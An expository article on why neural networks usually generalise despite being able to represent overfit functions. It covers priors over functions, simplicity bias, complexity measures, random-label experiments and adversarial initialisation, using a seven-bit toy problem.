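# Why neural networks rarely learn overfit functions they could represent: the argument from complexity and prior probability

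## What overfitting means, and how a network defines a prior over functions

A neural network is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right labels on a collection of labelled examples, the training set S. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on a small batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's purpose is to label new examples, so practitioners keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set T and check the trained network on those.

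A network overfits when it does well on S and badly on T. An interpolating function gives the right label on every training example, whatever it does elsewhere. An overfit function is an interpolating function with high error on examples outside S. Statisticians traditionally expect any model with too many parameters to overfit, because it can fit chance patterns in the data. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet they usually generalise, meaning that they also do well on T.

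One explanation is that overfit functions are complex and complex functions occupy very little of the space of possible weights, so training is unlikely to find one. The steps of this argument are easier to keep apart in a toy problem small enough to work through by counting.

### Functions from seven bits to one

The toy problem comes from a line of work at Oxford that includes *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). The input is a string of seven bits and the output is a single bit, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A function gives an answer for every input. If we list the inputs in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111, and write the answers in a row, we can represent the function as a string of 128 bits. (With two input bits, the function that outputs 1 when the bits differ is the string 0110.) There are 2^128 such strings,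 about 3.4 × 10^38.

Suppose we pick one function as the target and reveal its answers on 64 of the inputs, which we call S. We call the other 64 inputs T. The answers on T, which make up half of the string, are still free, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit S perfectly, and exactly one of them is the target.

Most of the rest are useless for predicting the answers on T. Flipping the answers of any function that fits S on all 64 test inputs gives another function that fits S, and the error rates of the two on T add up to 100%. The average error over all the fitting functions is therefore exactly one half, whatever the target. The number of mistakes is distributed like the number of heads in 64 fair coin tosses, so about 97% of the fitting functions get between 24 and 40 of the test inputs wrong. About one in 26,000 gets at least three quarters of them right, and about one in 220 billion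 gets at least 90% right.

So a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data would do no better than chance on unseen inputs. Mingard and colleagues use this "unbiased learner" as their baseline. More data would not improve its predictions. With 100 revealed answers, 2^28 functions still fit, and their average error on the remaining 28 inputs is still one half.

Any learner that does better than chance must favour some of the functions that fit its training data over others. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally well when averaged over all possible targets, so a learner that beats guessing on some targets must do worse than guessing on others. The preprint of the same paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), gives the example of the parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd. A trained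 network can do worse than guessing on this function. An explanation must therefore cover both which functions networks favour and why those functions suit the problems people give them.

The same counting applies to realistic problems if we consider only the labels a network gives to the inputs in S and T. With ten classes and 1,000 test images, 10^1000 labellings of S and T fit the training set perfectly.

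### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked in the untrained network for the source of a preference among functions. Their network for the seven-bit problem has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output, which makes 2,001 weights, including biases (constant offsets). A positive output counts as 1 and anything else as 0. They checked that this network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions.

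Each setting of the weights, θ, makes the network compute one function, f_θ. The parameter-function map, M, takes θ to f_θ. It maps many settings to the same function, because changing one weight by a tiny amount normally changes none of the 128 answers. Each function the network can compute therefore has its own region of weight space, and these regions need not be the same size.

Suppose someone draws the weights at random from a distribution P_par(θ), typically the bell curve that engineers use to set a network's weights before training. The probability that the resulting network computes f is

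P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the weights θ produce f and 0 if they do not. The integral adds up all the weight settings that produce f, counting each by how likely it is. P(f) is therefore a volume: the share of weight space that belongs to f, under the distribution from which the weights come. It is called the prior over functions because it involves no training data. It does depend on the architecture and on P_par, so "the prior of a neural network" is shorthand for the prior of one architecture with one way of drawing its weights.

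In the toy problem, one can estimate P(f) by drawing the weights 100 million times and counting how often each function appears. This works only for the common functions. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and any feasible sample would almost certainly not contain the same one twice.

### Conditioning on the training set

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. Write P(S|f) for the likelihood, the probability of the training labels if f is the true function. When the labels contain no noise, this is as simple as a likelihood can be: it equals 1 if f gives the right answer on every example in S, and 0 if f gets even one wrong. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the resulting posterior as

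P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S),

which is P(f)/P(S) for the functions that fit and zero for all others. The denominator P(S) is the sum of P(f) over every function that fits S, or in other words the probability that a network with random weights happens to get the whole training set right. It is the same number for every f. Among the functions that fit, then, the posterior is proportional to the prior. If one fitting function was a million times as probable as another before the data arrived, it is a million times as probable afterwards. The data strike functions off the list and never reorder the ones that remain.

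The formula describes a procedure that draws weights at random and keeps them only if the network fits S. With a uniform prior, every function has prior probability 2^-128 and the probability of fitting S is 2^-64, so each function that fits S has posterior probability 2^-64. This is the same as the unbiased learner, which has an error of one half. Under this procedure, any success on T must therefore come from an uneven prior.

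Any one bad function is unlikely to fit all 64 training examples. If the training inputs are chosen at random, a function that disagrees with the target on 4 of the 128 inputs fits S about 6% of the time, while one that disagrees on 32 of them fits about once in 800 billion tries. But there are so many bad functions that they still make up nearly all of the 2^64 functions that fit S. A prior that gives bad functions little weight to begin with changes that outcome.

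### Measuring complexity

The proposed explanation is that the prior favours simple functions. The standard definition of "simple" uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's string. The function that copies its last input bit has the string 010101…, which a short program can print by writing 01 sixty-four times. A string of 128 coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^119 programs of 118 bits or less, but 2^128 strings, so fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its string. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the great majority have close to the maximum complexity.

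The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) point out in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that such constants are provably negligible only for very complex objects, and that the objects in practical applications are often not complex enough. A 128-bit string is short enough that the constant may matter.

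A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. The obvious method is to run all programs in order of length and stop at the first one that prints the string, but some programs run forever, and no general test can identify these in advance. No other method can work either. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer one could use it to find the first string with a complexity of a billion bits and print it. That longer program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Compressing a string does always give an upper limit on K. Researchers therefore use substitutes for K, two of which matter here.

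Lempel-Ziv complexity, based on a 1976 compression method, measures how much new pattern a string contains. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts off a "word" each time the current stretch has not occurred earlier. For example, 0110 breaks into three words: 0, 1 and 10. Dingle and colleagues average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of its length. A string of all zeros or all ones scores just the logarithm. For the 128-bit strings of the toy problem, the logarithm is 7, so a constant function scores 7. The string 010101… scores 21 because the repetition after the first two words counts as a single third word.

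Lempel-Ziv complexity is a rough measure. It gives the four-bit string 0110 a score of 6, more than the string's length, and it stretches the scale for very complex strings. It can also miss regularities that are not repetitions. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor cannot distinguish them from noise. The score also depends on the order of the inputs, which is a choice of notation rather than a property of the function. Numerical order is simple to describe, though, so using it should add little complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with several other measures on the seven-bit problem, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. All the measures correlated, though they detected different regularities.

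Images have no such convenient string, so researchers often use the critical sample ratio instead. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines an example as critical if the network gives a different label to some other point within a small fixed distance of it, regardless of the true label. The ratio is the share of examples that are critical, or loosely the share that lie close to a decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. A complicated function is thought to cut the input space into many small regions, which puts more of the data near a boundary. Arpit and colleagues look for the nearby points with a search that follows the network's gradients with some added noise. The search can miss a point that exists, so it can understate the ratio.

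In the seven-bit problem, the nearby points are the inputs that differ in one bit, so one can check them all. For the function that outputs 1 only for 1111111, eight of the 128 inputs are critical, namely 1111111 and its seven neighbours, which gives a ratio of 6%. The function that copies its first bit has a ratio of 100%, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Parity also has a ratio of 100%. Yet copying one bit is one of the simplest functions, and its Lempel-Ziv score is only 21. The ratio and the Lempel-Ziv score can therefore differ widely as measures of complexity on particular functions, even if they agree on the whole.

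### The argument in five premises

With these definitions, the argument has five premises. The first four together imply that if we draw a network's weights at random until it fits S, the network will rarely compute an overfit function. The fifth extends that conclusion to trained networks. Each premise can fail while the other four hold.

1. **Networks can express overfit functions.** Some settings of the weights fit S and fail on T. If an architecture had no such settings, there would be nothing for a prior to explain. Arpit and colleagues separate what a network can represent from what training can reach on at least some dataset, and the puzzle is sharpest if overfit functions belong to both sets, as experiments with randomly labelled images suggest.

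2. **When the data have structure, overfit functions are complex.** Structure means here that some simple function produces the labels. To describe a typical overfit function one can describe the target and then list the exceptions, and it takes about 61 bits to say which 32 of the 64 test inputs to get wrong. The premise fails if the exceptions follow a pattern of their own. Suppose S happened to consist of exactly the 64 inputs that begin with 0. A function that agrees with the target on those inputs and gives the opposite answer on all the others would fit S and be wrong on every test input, at a cost of only a few bits more than the target.

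3. **Complex functions have low prior probability.** P(f) falls steeply as K(f) rises, a tendency known as simplicity bias, and a bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity gives a reason to expect it. But a map can be heavily biased without favouring what is simple. Dingle and colleagues built one that multiplies a 32-bit input by a matrix of random plus and minus ones and keeps only the signs of the result. Some outputs were far more common than others, and how common they were had nothing to do with their complexity.

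4. **This outweighs the number of complex functions.** A simple function may be much more probable than any given complex one, while the complex ones together are more probable still, because there are so many of them. Dingle and colleagues give this warning about their own result. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the prior probability of a function halved only with every second bit, a random network would nearly always compute something complex, even though each complex function on its own would be very rare.

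5. **Training roughly follows the prior.** Nobody trains a large network by drawing weights until some of them fit. The relevant quantity for practice is P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at f. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) puts the condition, the prior is a guide to trained networks only as long as SGD approximates Bayesian inference well enough. It need not. P_B(f|S) depends on how much of weight space computes f, whereas P_SGD(f|S) depends on how many starting points lead to f, and gradient descent could in principle funnel a great many starting points into a very small region.

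## 1995 to 2019: networks were expected to overfit, and were shown to be able to

The expectation that large networks overfit rests on a short calculation. Suppose a learner chooses its function from a fixed list, the hypothesis class H, and the m training examples are independent random draws. A function with error rate ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With |H| functions in the class, the chance that any function worse than ε fits the whole training set is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits S has an error rate of at most

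(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

In the seven-bit problem with 64 examples and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees an error of at most 26% for a class of 2^20 functions. For the class of all 2^128 functions, it gives 143%, which is no guarantee because error cannot exceed 100%. The formula has to cover any function the learner might pick that fits the examples, including the one with the highest error.

On continuous inputs a network can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists measure the flexibility of the class instead of counting its functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. To compute Rademacher complexity, theorists label the training inputs +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average that agreement over many rounds. A value of 1 means the class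 can match any labelling. Neural networks score very high on both measures. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that if the VC bounds were roughly tight, a network with even 100,000 weights should be useless on new data. But by the mid-2010s the best image classifiers were networks with tens of millions of weights.

Curve fitting shows what theorists were worried about. A polynomial of degree 9, with its ten coefficients, can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values. If the points are noisy measurements of a gentle curve, a low-degree polynomial misses most of them slightly but stays near the curve, while the degree-9 polynomial hits them all but can swing widely between them. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) uses a degree-9 polynomial in this way.

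Even a polynomial with many coefficients need not overfit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) fits polynomials of degree 150 with an added penalty of 2^j times the square of the jth coefficient. The penalty leaves all the wild curves in the class but ranks polynomials lower if they have large coefficients on high powers of x. The fit therefore uses high powers only where they reduce the error on the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

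In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" This was the first of four questions in a commentary he wrote after refereeing for the main neural network conference. The others were what the effective number of parameters is, why training does not head for a poor local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere), and when to stop training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* separates Breiman's first question from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. For example, choosing a smaller batch size can raise accuracy by up to 5%, which matters a great deal to engineers but cannot explain why the network does better than guessing.

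Before 2016, the leading hope was that trained networks are simple in some way that the number of weights does not reflect. In the 1990s, Peter Bartlett had proved a bound on generalization error that depends on the magnitude of the weights rather than their number. In 2014, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues argued from experiments that something other than network size limits capacity. If so, the functions that training can reach might form a small class, and the classical bounds would be useful again.

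### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The runs in this table used no explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions.

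| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

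The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but performed at chance level on the test set, because the labels they had learned were unrelated to the images. Training took only a small constant factor longer. The convolutional networks also fitted the training set when pure noise replaced the photographs, and they started to converge sooner on the noise than on real images with random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

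ImageNet is a much larger test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on it with random labels, without retuning.

These networks generalised even without regularisation, the obvious candidate explanation. The usual techniques are weight decay, which penalises large weights; data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops; and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, random crops and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the fully regularised network scored 77.84% and the unregularised one 59.80%, but guessing would score 0.1%. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted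 91.18% of its random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any outputs to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. In the seven-bit problem, multiplying the bits by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results turns each input into a different number from 0 to 127. The network has 128 hidden units, numbered from 0. Unit j outputs zero until the input number passes a threshold just below j, and its output rises steadily after that. Only unit 0 is active on input 0, so its output weight can set the answer there. Unit 1 outputs zero on input 0, so its output weight can set the answer on input 1 without changing the first answer, and so on for the remaining units. The network can therefore represent any of the 2^128 functions with 2 × 128 + 7 = 263 weights.

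Together, the random-label runs and the theorem support premise 1, that networks can express overfit functions. The random-label runs alone are not quite enough, because a network that has memorised random labels gets most of the true training labels wrong and so is not an overfit function for the real task. The theorem covers every labelling, including one with the true labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and wrong labels on its 10,000 test images. At the image size in these experiments, 122,352 weights are enough. However, the theorem's network needs one hidden unit per image, and the standard architectures are far narrower. These architectures did fit 50,000 arbitrary labels with apparent ease, and later researchers trained "poisoned" networks that fit the true training labels and fail elsewhere. The number of weights is also a poor guide to what a network fits in practice. *Just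 How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that the number of examples a network can fit depends on the data and nearly every part of the training routine. It also reports that stochastic training finds solutions that fit more examples, which is not what one would expect if its randomness limited memorisation.

The experiment also rules out any explanation that depends only on the images, architecture, optimiser and settings, because these were the same for the true-label and random-label runs. A measure of simplicity that ignores the labels must have the same value in both runs, so it cannot guarantee a test error below 90% on the true labels when the test error on random labels is 90%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the reachable functions had formed a simple class, random labels would have produced a high training error, but they produced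 a low training error and a high test error. A successful explanation therefore has to refer to the labels or to the particular function that training finds. The prior P(f) meets this requirement because it differs from one function to the next. On the complexity account, random labels lead to memorisation because no simple function fits them.

The experiment does not show how much of weight space the memorising functions occupy, or how often training on true labels would produce one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which these enormous models are simple. Their 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adds that training is easy with both true and random labels, so whatever makes it easy cannot explain why networks generalise.

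The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. The same researchers fitted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a kernel method. This method predicts from the similarity between images and finds its coefficients by solving one system of linear equations. It matched every training label exactly and had a test error of 1.2%, which regularisation did not improve.

### Real labels and random labels

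A network that can memorise might be memorising real data too, so Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between learning real data and memorising noise. They trained a fully connected network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, many examples were consistently right or consistently wrong, as one would expect if some follow common patterns and others do not. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied no more between examples than they would if every example had the same chance of being right in every run. They varied more than this when real images had random labels, so the network was still making some use of shared patterns.

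In another experiment they trained a small network, with two layers of 16 units, on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, and calculated how strongly each training image influenced the later training error. Only some of the real images had a large influence, but with random data nearly all of them did, which fits the idea that a memorising network has to store every example separately. They also found that, for a network with 4,096 units per hidden layer, enlarging the dataset towards 50,000 examples lengthened training much more when the data contained noise. This fits the same idea, because additional examples are partly redundant if they share a rule.

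In the most informative runs, 20% to 80% of the training examples had random labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The critical sample ratio, measured within a distance of 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, rose sharply over the same period. The network had learned the real pattern first and moved to a more complicated function only when it needed one to fit the remaining labels.

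This is good evidence that the complexity of the function a network learns depends on the labels, although the complexity measure used is known to give wrong results for some simple functions. It is weaker evidence about the cause. SGD might reach simple functions first because they fill more of weight space, or because gradients lead to them faster regardless of their volume, and these runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The runs do qualify the earlier finding on regularisation, since dropout in particular slowed the memorising of random labels considerably while reducing accuracy on real labels only slightly.

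### A hostile starting point

In all of these experiments, training began from ordinary random weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed only the starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them all. They then trained the network again from those weights, using the original images with the correct labels. Building this adversarial starting point requires neither the true labels nor any test data.

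The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

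Training with plain SGD on correct labels produced a network that fit all 50,000 examples but got 44% of new images wrong. Test accuracy fell across four architectures and four datasets, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. SGD can therefore reach overfit functions that a network can represent, even when the second round of training uses only correct labels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more for generalisation than researchers had thought. The hostile-start column supports them. The random-start column supports Zhang and colleagues, since plain SGD reached 84.8% without explicit regularisation. The two findings are compatible if regularisation mainly corrects for a bad start and random starts are seldom bad.

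The distances matter as much as the accuracies for the argument from prior probability. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved in training, relative to the size of the final weights. From a random start, plain SGD moved them by about 0.9 of that size to reach a perfect fit, whether the labels were true or random. From the hostile start, it typically moved them by about 0.2, making a small repair to a bad function before it stopped.

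This is consistent with premise 5, which concerns training from random weights, because random drawing would almost never produce the hostile start. But it rules out one way the premise could have been true. If SGD moved through weight space and settled in each region in proportion to its volume, its starting point would soon stop affecting the result. With plain SGD, the starting point evidently still matters on the timescale of ordinary training. If volume decides which function SGD finds, much of the effect must come through the distribution of starting points, so the case for the prior has to include that distribution.

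When ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD from random weights, it reached a solution that generalised well, although a badly generalising one was at least as close to those starting weights (a distance of 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the good one). Distance alone therefore does not explain the good outcomes either.

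## 2018 and 2019: the argument that complex functions have low prior probability

Training starts from a random draw of weights, and P(f) is the probability that a network with those weights already computes the function f. In 2018, researchers at Oxford argued that P(f) should be small whenever f is complex. Their argument comes from a theorem about data compression, and it has nothing to do with gradient descent and very little to do with neural networks.

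### Common functions have short descriptions

Suppose we rank all the functions a network can compute from most to least probable. At most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, because probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who has the network can in principle work out the ranking, so they can identify any of these functions from its position, which takes about ten bits to write down. A function with no short description must therefore have a low probability.

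Dingle and colleagues made this exact with a standard code. The code gives each function its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the function's probability, P(f). It names the function by writing the midpoint of that segment as a binary fraction, cut off after log2(1/P(f)) + 1 digits, with the logarithm rounded up. The cutoff moves the point by less than half the segment's length, so the point stays inside the segment. A function with probability 1/8 gets four digits, and one with probability 2^-100 gets 101.

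The recipient needs a program that turns the digits back into a function. The program runs through every setting of the weights, rounded to some finite precision, and notes which function each setting computes. It then adds up the probabilities, rebuilds the line and finds the segment. For the seven-bit network, with 32 bits per weight, this means 2^64,032 settings. But Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program and ignores its running time. So

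K(f | M) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c,

where K(f | M) is the length of the shortest description of f for someone who already has the parameter-function map M and the distribution of the weights, and c covers the fixed instructions. Someone who lacks M needs a description of it as well, which takes K(M) bits. Adding that and rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + c′).

Each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses the textbook form of this bound, whose constant is the length of the shortest program for the probability distribution, to within a fixed amount.

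The result builds on work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and Leonid Levin in the 1970s on a universal computer, one that can run any program, fed with random bits. For such a computer, the probability of an output x has both a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and random bits produce that program with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x must be at least that probable. Only the upper bound carries over to ordinary neural networks. They are not universal computers, and a short program for a function f is not guaranteed to correspond to a sizeable region of a network's weight space.

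How informative the ceiling is depends on K(M). Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the map has a short description: read in the weights, fill in the network, and evaluate it on every input. For reasonable architectures, this description grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits, n, while a typical function needs 2^n bits. With 20 input bits, a typical function needs about a million bits, far more than a program that simulates the network. With seven, it needs 128 bits, the size of 16 characters of text. Hardly any programming language could express a network simulator in so little space, so the theorem by itself rules out almost nothing on the seven-bit problem. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that no one has explained why their formula works as well as it does on small systems.

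A second problem is that any prior is a bias towards simplicity in some language, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, since one can always design a code that gives the shortest names to the most probable things. The derivation uses such a code. Its result is informative only because K(M) is small in a language that wasn't designed around the network, and the evidence for it has to come from complexity measures that don't use the network either.

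### From the theorem to a usable bound

No program can compute K(f), and the constants are unknown, so Dingle and colleagues replaced the theorem with an approximation that one can test:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for K(f), such as the Lempel-Ziv score, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. They assumed that the bound drops to 1/N at the highest complexity, where N is the number of possible outputs, which gives the estimate a = log2 N / max K̃. On the seven-bit problem, log2 N is 128 and max K̃ is somewhat more than 128, so a is a little below 1. The default value of b is 0, and a small sample is enough to correct it. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a 2025 paper on biology, still uses this form of the bound.

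Dingle and colleagues first tested the bound on systems other than neural networks, including a model of the body's daily clock with 15 adjustable parameters. In each of a million runs, they set every parameter at random to one of eight values and recorded at each of 50 moments whether the concentration of the end product was rising or falling. Most of the resulting 50-bit strings had probabilities within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound. Tests on RNA folding, a trading model and a model of plant growth gave similar results.

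The approximation requires a map that is nonlinear and simple compared with its typical output. The map must also have many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs, since otherwise the probabilities have little room to vary. Finally, it must not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, whose complexity a compressor overestimates. For a neural network, the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet all these conditions. They call the last one the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that no function in their samples had both high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score.

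The simplicity of the map matters most. Dingle and colleagues varied it by building square matrices in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so that the first row determines the whole matrix. Across 25,000 such matrices, a bias towards simple outputs appeared only when the first row was very simple. Random weights do not make a neural network complex in this sense, because the weights are the input to the map, not part of its description.

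If f is a labelling of 1,000 photographs, then M includes the photographs, which take far more bits to describe than the 1,000 yes-or-no labels. K(M) is then much larger than K(f), so the second inequality gives no useful bound. The inequality for K(f | M) still limits the probability of labellings that are complex for someone who already has the photographs. K(f | M) seems the right quantity for a classifier, though it is even harder to estimate than the complexity of a string.

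Even when every condition holds, the bound sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, so a map that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would satisfy it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* notes that the argument assumes a map is biased and predicts only the direction of the bias. Some networks are barely biased. When the units respond along an S-shaped curve (tanh) and the random weights are very large, P(f) can appear uniform, even though the program for such a network is hardly longer than the program for an ordinary one. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, from 2024, still describes the question of which systems show the bias as unresolved.

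Simple functions can also have probabilities far below the upper bound. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis studied such cases in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) and found that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs have little probability in total. A randomly drawn input therefore usually gives an output near the bound on a logarithmic scale, while an output picked from a list of all outputs may well be far below it. This doesn't guarantee that any particular function is near the bound, and the function that solves a given problem may be far below it.

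### Why overfit functions are complex

This argument applies to overfitting only if overfit functions are complex. When the training inputs are selected at random, a counting argument shows that overfit functions nearly always are. On the seven-bit problem, a given function that is wrong on 32 inputs has about a 1 in 800 billion chance of fitting S, and fewer than 2^30 functions (about a billion) have descriptions shorter than 30 bits. So the chance that any of them gets 32 or more inputs wrong and still fits S is at most about 1 in 750. The classical guarantee for a fixed list of functions uses the same calculation, and here the list is every function with a short description.

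An overfit function needs the extra bits because it treats the training examples differently from all others, and its description must somehow record which ones they were. Ebtekar and colleagues have an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where the numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The formula x fits them, and so does

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

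The added product is zero at the three training inputs and nowhere else. If the target is x, the longer formula is wrong on all 16 remaining inputs. It also contains the training inputs, so fitting a fourth example would require a fourth bracket, while the formula x stays the same however many examples there are.

It is useful to estimate the complexity of two kinds of overfit function separately. Suppose the target function takes seven bits and returns the last one, and the training set is 64 inputs chosen at random.

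A function of the first kind gives the right answers on S and arbitrary answers everywhere else, as if someone had tossed a coin for each test input. It will be wrong on about 32 inputs. There are about 2^100 ways to choose 32 exceptions from 128 inputs, so listing them normally costs about 100 bits on top of the rule. (A reader who already knew which inputs were in S would need only 61, but the prior does not depend on S, so the larger figure is the relevant one.)

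The second kind is a lookup table with a default answer. It stores the training inputs whose label is 1 and outputs 0 for everything else. It is much more orderly than the first kind and takes fewer bits to specify. The table contains about 32 of the 64 inputs that end in 1, and specifying which ones takes about 61 bits. It outputs 0 for every test input, so it is wrong about half the time, no better than the coin.

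| Function that fits S | Labels from a short rule | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | a few bits | none exists |
| Lookup table with default 0 | about 61 bits more than the rule | about 100 bits |
| Arbitrary answers outside S | about 100 bits more than the rule | about 128 bits |

If a were 1 and both functions had the highest probability the bound allows, the rule would be 2^61 times as probable as the table, or about two billion billion times. The bound doesn't guarantee the second condition. It limits how probable the table can be, but the rule could be far less probable than its own upper limit.

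With random labels the comparison reverses, because almost certainly no simple function fits them. Any given function fits 64 coin-toss labels with probability 2^-64, and fewer than 2^54 functions have descriptions under 54 bits, so the chance that any of those functions fits is below 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on S therefore discards all the simple functions, however large their share of weight space, and spreads the posterior over complex functions that store the labels in one way or another. The argument thus predicts memorisation, which is how it accounts for the random-label runs of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The 50,000 random labels, in ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits of information, and any function that fits them all must contain those bits.

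A few wrong labels make much less difference. If five of the 64 training labels are wrong, describing the rule with a list of five exceptions takes about 28 more bits than describing the rule alone, and the total is still well below what a table needs. The argument then predicts a function that reproduces the five wrong labels and follows the rule elsewhere.

### Sampling random networks

The theorem cannot show that networks are biased, so Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for bias by sampling. They used their network for the seven-bit problem, which has standard ReLU hidden units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. They drew its weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. They then repeated this with 10^7 draws for several other bell-shaped and uniform distributions with different spreads, and found that the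 choice of distribution made very little difference.

A few functions were enormously more common than the rest. Ranked by frequency, they followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N), with N = 2^128.

Because ln N is about 88.7, the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues took its good fit as a sign that the law holds over the whole ranking, in which case P(f) would span about 39 orders of magnitude.

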